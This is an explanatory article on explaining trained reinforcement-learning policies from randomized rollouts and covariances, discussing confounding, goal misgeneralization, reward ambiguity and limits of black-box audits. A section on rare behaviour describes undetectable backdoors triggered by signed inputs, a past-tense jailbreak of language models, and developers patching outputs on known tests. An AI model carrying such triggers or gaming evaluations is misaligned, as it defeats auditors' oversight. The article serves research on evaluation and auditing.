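# Explaining trained policies from covariances over rollouts, without access to their internals

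## Trained policies, rollouts and covariance

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for good results. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions. Explaining a policy means working out which of its decisions, or which features of its observations, affect whether it succeeds or fails. Some methods try to do this without looking inside the network. An analyst runs the policy many times, changes some of its actions or inputs at random, and measures how the changes vary with the outcome.

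The idea is easiest to see on a small task, such as the one *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) takes from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent has to cross a 7×7 grid to reach a goal on the far side of a wall. The wall has one hole, and the positions of both change from run to run. At each step the agent can turn or move forward, and it sees only a cone of squares ahead of it. The reward for reaching the goal falls from close to 1 for an early arrival to 0.1 at the last step, and the run ends after 322 steps. The trained policy averages a reward of 0.88.

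In a run of fifteen steps, the agent makes fifteen decisions, most of them "move forward". The turn towards the hole is the obvious candidate for the decision that got it to the goal. The scores that Pouget and colleagues computed along one path are broadly consistent with this, since places where the agent has to turn rank above places where it walks straight. But some states in the right-hand column also scored high, and the picture alone does not show why.

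How much a decision matters also depends on which other action it is compared with. Pouget and colleagues mostly compare it with repeating the previous action. On a straight stretch the policy repeats that action anyway, so by this standard the decision doesn't matter. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) uses a random action instead, in grids containing lava that the agent must avoid. By that standard, the same step along a corridor matters a little, because the random action might be a turn that wastes time.

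### States, actions and returns

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the parts of a Markov decision process, the usual formal description of such a task. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, and an action *a* is what the agent does in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given *s* and *a*, and a reward function gives a number, the reward, for taking *a* in *s*. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, written π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, written π(a|s), and samples one action from that distribution.

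The grid agent never has the full state. It receives an observation, a partial view of the grid, and two different positions can produce the same observation. Pouget and colleagues nevertheless call the observation a state. They define a decision as a state together with the action the policy takes in it, so one decision may correspond to several positions on the grid.

A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that ends when the task finishes or time runs out. Papers also call it an episode, an execution or a trajectory. The return is the total reward collected in one rollout. Many papers discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return from that state. In the grid, the only reward comes at the goal, so the return is that reward, or zero if the agent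 never reaches the goal.

Returns measure a policy's performance but explain little about its behaviour. An average return of 0.88 could come from a policy that reaches the goal in every run but takes about 43 steps on average, which would mean a lot of wandering on such a small grid. The same average could come from a policy that needs only 15 steps when it succeeds but misses the goal in one run out of twelve. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* that cumulative reward gives only limited insight into behaviour. They also raise the credit assignment problem, which is that a single number at the end of a run does not show which actions produced it.

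A trained policy is hard to explain from its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kekić and colleagues give the familiar reason that these networks have a great many parameters and it is hard to follow intuitively how they turn observations into actions.

Size is only part of the problem. Suppose someone replaced the grid network with a printed table that listed the action for every possible view. Nothing inside the policy would be hidden, but the table would not show which entries matter, because that depends on what the environment does next. Policy and environment form a closed loop. Bewley (2020) describes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* how a difference in one action leads to a different next state, after which two policies can drift into separate regions of the state space. An agent that misses its turn at the hole soon meets views it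 would never otherwise have met, and whether the mistake is fatal depends on how well the policy acts on those views. The agent's success therefore depends on the environment as well as on the weights, which determine only what it would do in each state.

### What counts as black-box access

An analyst has black-box access to a policy if she can see or query its inputs and outputs, but not its weights, its activations (the intermediate values the network computes) or its gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its inputs or weights). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and contrasts it with white-box access, which includes access to the weights, activations and gradients and also allows further training. The definition does not mention the environment, so for a policy that acts over time,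 we need to distinguish three situations.

The analyst may have only logs of the states, actions and rewards from past rollouts. Such logs might show that the grid agent turned every time it encountered the hole. They would then contain no runs in which it encountered the hole and did not turn, so the analyst would have nothing to compare those runs with.

She may instead be able to query the policy with inputs of her own choosing, including ones that no rollout would produce. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains single actions this way. Its algorithm searches outward from a state for the connected region in which the policy's action stays the same, and for the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. This shows how the policy responds near that state, but it does not by itself show how good the action is, because the search doesn't require playing the game to the end.

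Alternatively, the analyst may be able to run the policy in an environment that she can reset, and override its actions during the run. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) gives pseudocode for a sampling procedure that needs only this access. The procedure resets the environment, passes on either the policy's action or a default action at each step, and adds up the reward. This requires more control over the environment but no more access to the policy's internals. The analyst doesn't need to feed the policy artificial inputs, and she only has to reset the environment to the start, not restore a saved state from the middle of a run. She does need an environment where failure does little harm. Pouget and colleagues mention testing a car, with "was there a crash?" as the outcome and driving straight on as the default action, which would clearly have to be done in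 a simulator.

Fields use access labels differently, so readers can learn little from the label alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, classifies logs and traces of an agent's actions as grey-box access because a company deploying the model holds them and an outside regulator usually does not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but even that includes the ability to query the model.

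An analyst who can see the agent's actions may not be able to see the probabilities behind them. When the agent turns left at the hole, the network may have given "left" a probability of 99 per cent or 51 per cent. If the policy is stochastic, an analyst who can query it can estimate this probability by repeating the query. With 100 queries and a true probability of one half, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the policy always takes its most probable action, repeating the query does not help, because the answer is "left" every time. Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly lists output logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, among the kinds of access that go deeper than sampling through an interface. Methods that override whole decisions do not need these probabilities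 or logits. They require a record of which state the agent was in, whether the policy's own action was carried out, and how the run ended.

### Covariance and the regression coefficient

What remains is to turn such records into a measure of importance. The variance of a quantity X is its average squared distance from its own mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. The covariance of two quantities multiplies their distances from their means and averages the products:

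Cov(X, Y) = average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y)

The covariance of X and Y is positive when they tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and near zero when there is no linear tendency either way. Its size depends on the units of X and Y. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which has no units and lies between −1 and 1. Dividing it by the variance of X alone gives the regression coefficient. This is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, or how much Y changes on average per unit of X.

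This example uses eight invented rollouts of the grid policy. In each, one coin toss determines whether the agent turns at the hole, as the policy decided, or repeats its previous action. A second toss determines the same for a step on a straight stretch. A 1 means that the agent kept the policy's decision.

| Rollout | Turn kept | Straight step kept | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
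| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean return is 0.55, and each decision has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The covariance of the turn with the return is 0.125, so the regression coefficient is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. This equals the difference between the mean return with the turn (0.8) and without it (0.3). The same holds for any 0/1 variable that equals 1 in a share *p* of the runs, because its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its covariance with the return is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in means. The correlation is about 0.75. Measuring the return in hundredths would multiply the covariance and the coefficient by 100 but would not change the correlation. The straight step has a covariance of exactly zero with the return, as it should if the repeated action and the policy's own are the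 same, although eight real rollouts would rarely give exactly zero.

Because a coin flip alone decided which runs kept the turn, the coefficient of 0.5 estimates the turn's contribution. In an ordinary log the policy always acts, so the column for the turn contains only ones. Its variance is therefore zero, and the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A covariance matrix is a square table of the covariances between several quantities. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the covariance of quantity *i* with quantity *j*, and the diagonal holds the variances. For the two decisions above, both diagonal entries are 0.25, and the other entries are zero because the two coins were independent.

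Principal components summarise such a matrix when it is large. The first component is the weighted combination of the quantities (with the squared weights adding up to 1) that has the greatest variance. The second has the greatest variance among combinations at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If two decisions each had variance 0.25 and their covariance were 0.20, the first component would weight them equally and account for 0.45 of the total variance of 0.50. The second, in which one decision goes up as the other goes down, would account for the remaining 0.05. Large weights in the same component mark quantities that vary together. If the covariance of these two decisions were zero, as in the eight rollouts,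 no direction would have more variance than another, so the choice of components would be arbitrary. Components also depend on the units of measurement, so analysts often rescale every quantity to the same variance first.

Explanations of policies from behaviour rely mainly on three covariances. One is the covariance between keeping a decision and the outcome, as in the table. For each state, Pouget and colleagues count the successful and failed rollouts in which the agent kept the decision, and the successful and failed rollouts in which it took the default action. These four counts determine the covariance, although Pouget and colleagues do not use that term.

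Levin and Chockler use another covariance, the one between decisions, to find groups of states that matter jointly. With independent coin tosses, the expected covariance across all rollouts is zero. A nonzero covariance appears when the analyst selects or weights the rollouts by outcome, as Levin and Chockler do, because decisions that help each other then occur together among the successes more often than they would by chance.

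The last is the covariance between random noise added to an input or action and the response. It suits quantities such as a joint angle or a motor force, which an analyst can change slightly instead of replacing. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) add the noise to a model's inputs and take the model's output as the response. For independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every input, they prove that the best linear fit gives input *i* a coefficient equal to its covariance with the output, divided by σ². This is the regression coefficient again, and they show that it equals the model's gradient averaged over the same noise. An analyst without access to gradients can therefore estimate a smoothed gradient from queries. Kekić and colleagues add the noise to the actions and take the return of the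 whole rollout as the response. The covariance between noise and return is the simplest summary of the resulting data, but they fit a more flexible, nonlinear model.

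## Which questions input-output behaviour can answer

Someone watching the grid agent might ask which of its decisions affect the return, which features of its view make it turn, what it would do on a different grid, what its network computes to produce an action, or what goal it is pursuing. Answering these questions requires different kinds of access, and no amount of testing can fully answer some of them.

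An analyst who can override a policy's actions can find out which decisions affect the return, as in the eight invented rollouts. She could not learn this from the weights alone, because the return also depends on the environment.

To learn which inputs change an action, an investigator has to choose the inputs herself. For example, she can shift a hole by one square in the agent's view, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still turns. She can answer the question this way for every input she has time to test. If the policy has a memory, its input includes everything it has observed so far in the run, so she has to replay those observations too.

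Logs settle neither question, even when they are long and the quantities in them vary.

### Why logs mislead

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks that learn to drive this way. The car's dashboard has a lamp that lights whenever the driver brakes. One network sees both the road and the dashboard, and learns to brake when the lamp is on. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked, and learns to brake for pedestrians. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The lamp comes on after braking begins, so a network that waits for it may never brake.

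Suppose the log covers 1,000 moments, and the lamp is lit in exactly the 200 when the driver brakes. The covariance of two 0/1 quantities is the share of cases in which both are 1, minus the product of the shares in which each is 1. Here that is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the correlation is 1.

An analyst receives one of the networks and wants to know whether it brakes because of the lamp. She shows it the same 1,000 images, but tosses a coin for each to decide whether the lamp appears lit. If the lamp is lit in exactly half of the braking moments and exactly half of the non-braking moments, she gets one of the last two rows of this table.

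| | Brakes when lamp is on | Brakes when lamp is off | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's log | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.16 |
| Network that watches for pedestrians, lamp random | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0 |
| Network that watches the lamp, lamp random | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.25 |

On the original images the two networks brake at the same moments, so she cannot tell from the log which one she has. The lamp and braking vary together in these images because they share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder. A driver who was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago has lit the lamp and is usually still braking now. Once a coin toss sets the lamp, past braking no longer affects it, and any remaining covariance, apart from a small amount due to chance in the tosses, comes from the network's response to the lamp.

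De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in standard test problems (a simulated car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games) by adding the previous action to the policy's input. All the policies reached almost zero error on expert data that they had not trained on. But when the policies chose the actions, those with the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

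They also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policies with access predicted the demonstrations better, but they drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide margins of error). Scoring the policies only against logs would therefore have favoured the ones that drove worse.

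*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the previous action as a widespread source of this confusion, and *GABRIL* (2025), which steers training with records of where human players look, still describes the confusion as common. The remedies often involve an experiment. For example, *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a run's starting state to help find the inputs a policy should ignore.

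One remedy from de Haan and colleagues resembles the covariance methods. They train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, run it with different subsets, and use linear regression to predict the return from which inputs were on. Inputs that help the policy earn reward get higher coefficients. The method requires a specially trained network, so it cannot explain a finished policy that somebody else supplies.

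Confounding also distorts estimates of how decisions affect the return. Suppose a driving policy brakes hard when a crash is already likely, and the car crashes in 20% of the runs with hard braking and in 1% of the others. Hard braking then appears to raise the risk by 19 percentage points, and more logged runs would only make this wrong estimate more precise. To measure the actual effect, the analyst can override the braking in a random half of those emergencies. If 60% of the overridden runs end in a crash, compared with 20% when the car brakes hard, then hard braking lowers the risk by 40 points.

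### Other environments

An analyst who wants to know how a policy behaves in another environment can run it there if she can build or simulate that environment. Otherwise she has to extrapolate from the environments she has, and experiments in those may not distinguish between the possibilities she cares about.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" both led to success. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication.

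The agent might instead have been heading for the tall wall behind the coin, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right" over that explanation. The ambiguity also affected what agents learned, since those trained with the coin placed at random in only 2% of levels were much better at pursuing it.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an agent's behaviour in one environment can reveal about its behaviour in another. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will turn out best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where it was observed.

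Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how patients fare under both, and wants to predict the system's choice if a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at the same level. Two internal models fit all the observations but favour opposite treatments. Without the observations, the system's expected gain from one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The observations narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the system could still choose either treatment.

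Watching the agent in several environments gives tighter bounds. Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's past behaviour rules out no action if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how. These results are for an idealised agent. A real policy whose model of the world is slightly wrong would be harder to predict, because allowing for such errors widens the bounds.

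### What a policy computes and what it aims at

An analyst who sees only inputs and actions cannot distinguish two policies that take the same action on every input she tries, however differently they work. The printed table of actions imagined earlier would steer the grid agent exactly as the network does, so even if she tried every possible view, she could not tell which of the two was choosing the actions. To learn how the network computes its actions, she needs its weights and activations.

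Behaviour can still reveal some of what a policy must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that take a goal as input and can achieve many goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. Its algorithm gives the policy a choice between two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. A competent policy tends to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices across many such pairs reveal how likely the environment is to move from one state to another.

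For a transition with probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))), where *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If *P* is one half, *n* is 51 and δ is zero, the error is at most 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the method recovers nothing from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Its estimates for rare transitions can also have large relative errors. The method does not reveal any mechanism either. A printed table with an entry for every situation and goal would pass the same test, and would "contain" a world model in the same sense.

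A policy's goal is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. One way to construct such rewards is to give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), with zero for states that end the run, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. If Φ is larger near the goal, the grid agent now gains reward for each step closer and loses reward for each step back, but its best policy is the same as when it was rewarded only at the goal.

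As Skalse and colleagues point out, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for the purpose at hand. It matters more when the environment changes. For example, a reward for walking through walls would never show in the agent's behaviour while the walls were solid.

An analyst who can choose the environments can infer more about an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover it as fully as theory permits. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are typically enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, if the agent's choices are partly random in a specified way. Both results assume that the agent is pursuing some reward,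 but a trained network might instead have learned a collection of habits that no simple reward describes.

Some questions about an agent's aims cannot be answered from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes its decision would benefit a person equally if that person belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is consistent with the agent believing this, so an observer could never establish that the agent intends to be unfair in this sense.

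### Rare behaviour

Agreement on every tested input is also weak evidence about behaviour that rarely occurs. If a policy fails only when it meets a trigger that appears in one rollout per million, 10,000 rollouts have about a 1% chance of including that trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of runs needed to meet a trigger of probability ε with probability 1 − η as ln(1/η)/ε, which is about three million for a 95% chance of meeting this one. Until the trigger appears, it has no variance in the data, and so no covariance with the outcome.

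If a policy completes *n* rollouts without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/*n* the probability of seeing no failures would be about 5%. After 10,000 rollouts without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate of the trigger above.

This bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely driven in snow during testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. He proves a limit for models whose safe and unsafe versions behave identically until the trigger appears. Let the trigger have probability ε in tests and δ in use, and let *L* be the difference in average loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) between inputs with and without it. Any method of estimating the risk in use from *m* random tests then has an expected error of at least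 (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ on some model. If the one-in-a-million trigger is present in half of use and *L* is 1, the expected error on that model after 10,000 tests is at least 0.12.

An analyst who suspects that snow causes the problem can test the policy in snow. But if she has no idea where the trigger is, choosing her inputs cleverly doesn't help. Srivastava shows that when the trigger is placed at random, each new query still has only probability ε of hitting it.

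*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for inferring from tests how a system will behave in use: enough tests to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent actual use, and robustness beyond the cases tested. The 3/*n* rule addresses only the number of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases where the other two conditions fail. For instance, benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and researchers have got around language models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

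Someone may also hide a trigger on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm can build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval. The classifier behaves normally unless the application carries a valid digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key.

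Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if she can query both. The proof concerns classifiers, not policies that act over time. But a policy that picks one of a few actions from an image works much like a classifier at each step, and random changes to its actions or inputs would be no more likely than the tester's queries to produce a valid signature.

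### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues conclude from such limits that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. The results depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also criticise black-box explanations because many fail to identify which inputs cause an output.

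They argue that access to the internals would help because gradients can guide the search for inputs that cause failure, and further training can bring out abilities that a developer has suppressed. One of their examples is an auditor who suspects that a language model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, she can only collect answers and look for a pattern. If she could show that the model's activations do not encode whether the user is liberal or conservative, she would have stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on the user's politics.

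In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. They find that the training data, the training procedure and the network's architecture are each compatible with many different models, so only tests of the trained model show how it behaves, as a crash test does for a car. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, cover situations that have not yet arisen, and still work after a developer changes the architecture.

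Cen and Alur accept that such tests cannot show everything, for example what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They mention that around 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula might have questioned the weighting earlier.

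Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not always sufficient, but they go too far when they describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only for the inputs tested, and only if the system in use is the one the auditor examined. Casper and colleagues are right that internals provide more evidence, but examining the weights does not guarantee a faithful account either. For one family of models, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the full weights and training data.

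The objection about causes is much weaker when the task is only to find which decisions a return depends on, because randomly overriding decisions removes the confounding that makes other black-box explanations misleading. The objections about finite queries and chosen inputs still apply.

Auditors' access also depends on companies and the law. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access, with limited documentation. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that its rules call for data from the tools' past use and allow test data only when there is too little past data, so the auditor often starts with a log. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent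 audits of very large online platforms and provides for researchers to get special access to data. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to allow deeper access without leaking a model, such as running an auditor's code on the developer's own servers or hosting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors.

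## Designing the rollouts

An analyst who can override a policy's actions has to make five choices before she starts, which Pouget and colleagues list as the adjustable parts of their method. She chooses a default action to replace the policy's own, a test that separates successful rollouts from failed ones, a rule for treating similar states as one, the probability of replacing each decision, and the number of rollouts. The first three largely determine the question she is asking. The number of rollouts mostly affects how precise the answer is, and the probability of replacement affects both the question and the precision.

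### The default action

The default can be a single fixed action, a rule, or a second complete policy. For an agent that moves around, the obvious simple choice is to repeat the previous action, which is the main default Pouget and colleagues use. But when the policy itself chooses to repeat its previous action, as in the grid agent's straight steps, that decision gets an effect of zero, however much depends on it.

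Suppose a car is driving straight along a narrow bridge. It gets across in 90% of runs if it keeps going straight, and in 30% if it steers left or right. Going straight has no effect relative to repeating the previous action, since that action was also to go straight. But it raises the success rate by 40 percentage points relative to choosing randomly among the three actions, which succeeds in 50% of runs on average.

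A random action also requires no knowledge of the task, but it means comparing the policy with actions nobody would consider. Every step on the bridge then looks important, which is true but doesn't help an analyst who wants a short list. Pouget and colleagues expect a random action to be generally worse than a default suited to the environment.

They also measured how much the choice of default action matters by repeating their experiments with a random default. For each default, they built pruned policies, which keep only the top-ranked decisions and take the default action everywhere else. They recorded the smallest share of steps in which a pruned policy had to follow the original policy to recover 90% of its performance. With the random default, this share rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Among the Atari games, it rose by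 54 percentage points in Pong and 41 in Breakout, but fell by 26 in Phoenix. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, no pruned policy reached 90% with the random default, although some had with the standard one.

Pouget and colleagues say that these differences are small in most games and that the choice of default "has no effect on our conclusions". Their figures for steps do not support the first statement. In seven of the fifteen tasks that had reached 90% with the standard default, the share of steps changed by 10 points or less. It changed by more in five, and the other three failed.

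The second statement holds for their broadest conclusion, since with either default, keeping the top-ranked states recovers the return with far fewer states than keeping states chosen at random. But the experiments don't show whether the same decisions matter under both defaults, because the pruned policies also take the new default wherever they don't follow the original policy. Changing the default therefore changes both the ranking and the actions taken outside the top-ranked states, and the results don't separate the two effects.

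An effect is always a difference from what the default would have achieved, so changing the default can change the ranking, as in the bridge example. An analyst could reasonably ask whether it mattered that the car turned here instead of carrying on, or whether it matters what the car does here. These questions need different defaults, so a ranking means little unless the analyst says which default she used.

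### The outcome

Pouget and colleagues mark each rollout as a pass or a fail because their scoring formulas come from software testing, where each test passes or fails. In MiniGrid, a rollout passes if its return is at least 0.8, which means reaching the goal within about 70 steps. In CartPole, the return must be the maximum of 200, so a pass means the pole never fell and the cart never left its track.

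The result can depend heavily on where the line is drawn. In the eight invented rollouts of the grid agent, the four that kept the turn at the hole returned 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, and the four that replaced it returned 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.

| Condition for a pass | Passes with turn kept | Passes with turn replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return above 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| Return at least 0.65 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 100 points |
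| Return at least 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50 points |
| Return at least 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 points |

A pass condition suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car crashed, and it stops a few very high scores from dominating the estimate. But it ignores differences in score among rollouts that all pass or all fail. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that a decision that matters only after the agent has reached the threshold will not count as important.

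This could be a serious limitation in their Atari experiments. For 14 of the 23 games, they list the condition as a reward of at least zero. Taken literally, every Breakout rollout would meet that condition, because the score cannot be negative. Elsewhere they describe the condition as receiving more than a given reward, so with a threshold of zero a single point would be enough. The Breakout policy averages 19.6 points in the time allowed, so decisions that help it win later points would then count only if they also helped it win the first.

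These thresholds were chosen to balance passes and failures, and were lowered if too many rollouts failed. Balance makes the data more informative. If only ten rollouts in a thousand fail, everything the analyst learns about failure comes from those ten. But a threshold chosen this way reflects how much damage the replacements do, which may have little to do with what the analyst cares about. If she wants to explain crashes, she has to keep crashing as the failure condition and adjust the replacement rate instead.

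McNamee and Chockler avoid the threshold by using the return itself. Levin and Chockler use a pass condition to select which rollouts to record and the average return to weight them.

The outcome can also be just part of the return. Kekić and colleagues study a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright in runs of 200 steps. They disturb the motor's force during the first 75 steps and count the reward only from the remaining 125. Because the reward includes a small penalty for using force, this excludes the disturbance's immediate effect on the penalty but keeps its later consequences.

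### State abstraction

Comparing rollouts that kept a decision with rollouts that replaced it requires the same state to occur in many rollouts. The grid agent's views recur often enough that Pouget and colleagues use them as they are. A CartPole state is four continuous numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity), and the same combination almost never occurs twice. Levin and Chockler point out that their procedure does not work without some way of dividing a continuous state space into discrete states.

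For CartPole, Pouget and colleagues round the four numbers that describe the state and drop their signs, so that a state and its mirror image are treated as the same state. For the Atari games, they crop the image to the playing area and enlarge important objects so that these aren't lost in the steps that follow. They then convert the image to greyscale, shrink it to 18 by 14 pixels and round each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8.

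An abstraction that is too fine leaves most states with too few visits. The Atari images can still take about 10²⁴⁰ values, and although a game produces only a tiny fraction of these, there can be too many for a thousand rollouts to cover well. When Pouget and colleagues tested their pruned policies in Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited had never come up during the ranking.

An abstraction that is too coarse combines different situations into one state. If one state covers two equally common situations, and the decision is worth 60 points in one and nothing in the other, the estimate will be about 30 points no matter how many rollouts the analyst runs.

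The abstraction also has to fit the default action. Dropping the signs in CartPole works if the default treats left and right alike. Pouget and colleagues explain that it would fail if the default were "move right", because moving right steadies a pole that leans right but topples one that leans left. Their random default may have a milder version of this problem. They draw the random action once per state and reuse it whenever the agent returns to that state. If they reuse it across all the states that the abstraction merges, the default pushes the cart the same way whichever way the pole leans. That might explain part of the 39-point rise in CartPole, but they do not test it.

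An abstraction built for one game can do better than a general one. For Breakout, extracting only the positions of the ball and the paddle, rounded to the nearest ten pixels, reduced the share of steps in which the pruned policy needed the original policy by 13 percentage points. Levin and Chockler also expect features of this kind to work better than shrunken images, and suggest that a pretrained image network such as CLIP might supply them. But an analyst who picks features by hand decides in advance what can matter. If she leaves the bricks out of her Breakout features, she cannot discover that a decision matters only when few bricks remain.

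### Replacing decisions on the fly

The most direct design would be to choose a set of states before each rollout and replace the policy's decisions in those states. With only 30 states there are already more than a billion possible sets, and in a large environment most of the chosen states would never come up. Pouget and colleagues therefore make the choice during the rollout:

1. Start the rollout with no states marked.
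2. At each step, convert the agent's current state into its abstract state.
3. If this abstract state is new to the rollout, mark it as replaced with probability μ, the replacement rate, and otherwise mark it as kept.
4. If it is not new, use the mark it already has.
5. Take the default action in a replaced state and the policy's action in a kept one.
6. When the rollout ends, record whether it passed, and for every state that the agent visited, record the mark.

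Remembering the kept states is as important as remembering the replaced ones. With a replacement rate of 0.2 and a fresh draw at every visit, a state visited ten times would have an 89% chance of being replaced at least once. A lost agent often revisits the same states, so replaced states would appear more often in bad rollouts because those rollouts were already going badly.

A single draw at the first visit to a state determines whether the rollout keeps or replaces the policy's decision there. Nothing earlier in the rollout affects this draw, so among the rollouts that reach the state, those that keep the decision and those that replace it have the same mix of starting positions and earlier replacements, apart from chance. Any difference in their outcomes beyond chance comes from the decision.

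The comparison should include only rollouts that reach the state. Suppose the agent reaches a straight step close to the goal in 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and the other 600 all fail. The step makes no difference, so the pass rate among the 400 is 90% whether the step is kept or replaced. With a replacement rate of 0.2, 288 of 320 rollouts pass with the step kept and 72 of 80 pass with it replaced, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If the analyst also counted the 600 rollouts that never reached the step as "not kept", she would compare 90% with 72 out of 680, or about 11%, and find an effect of 79 points. Pouget and colleagues avoid this error by updating a state's counts only from the rollouts that visited it.

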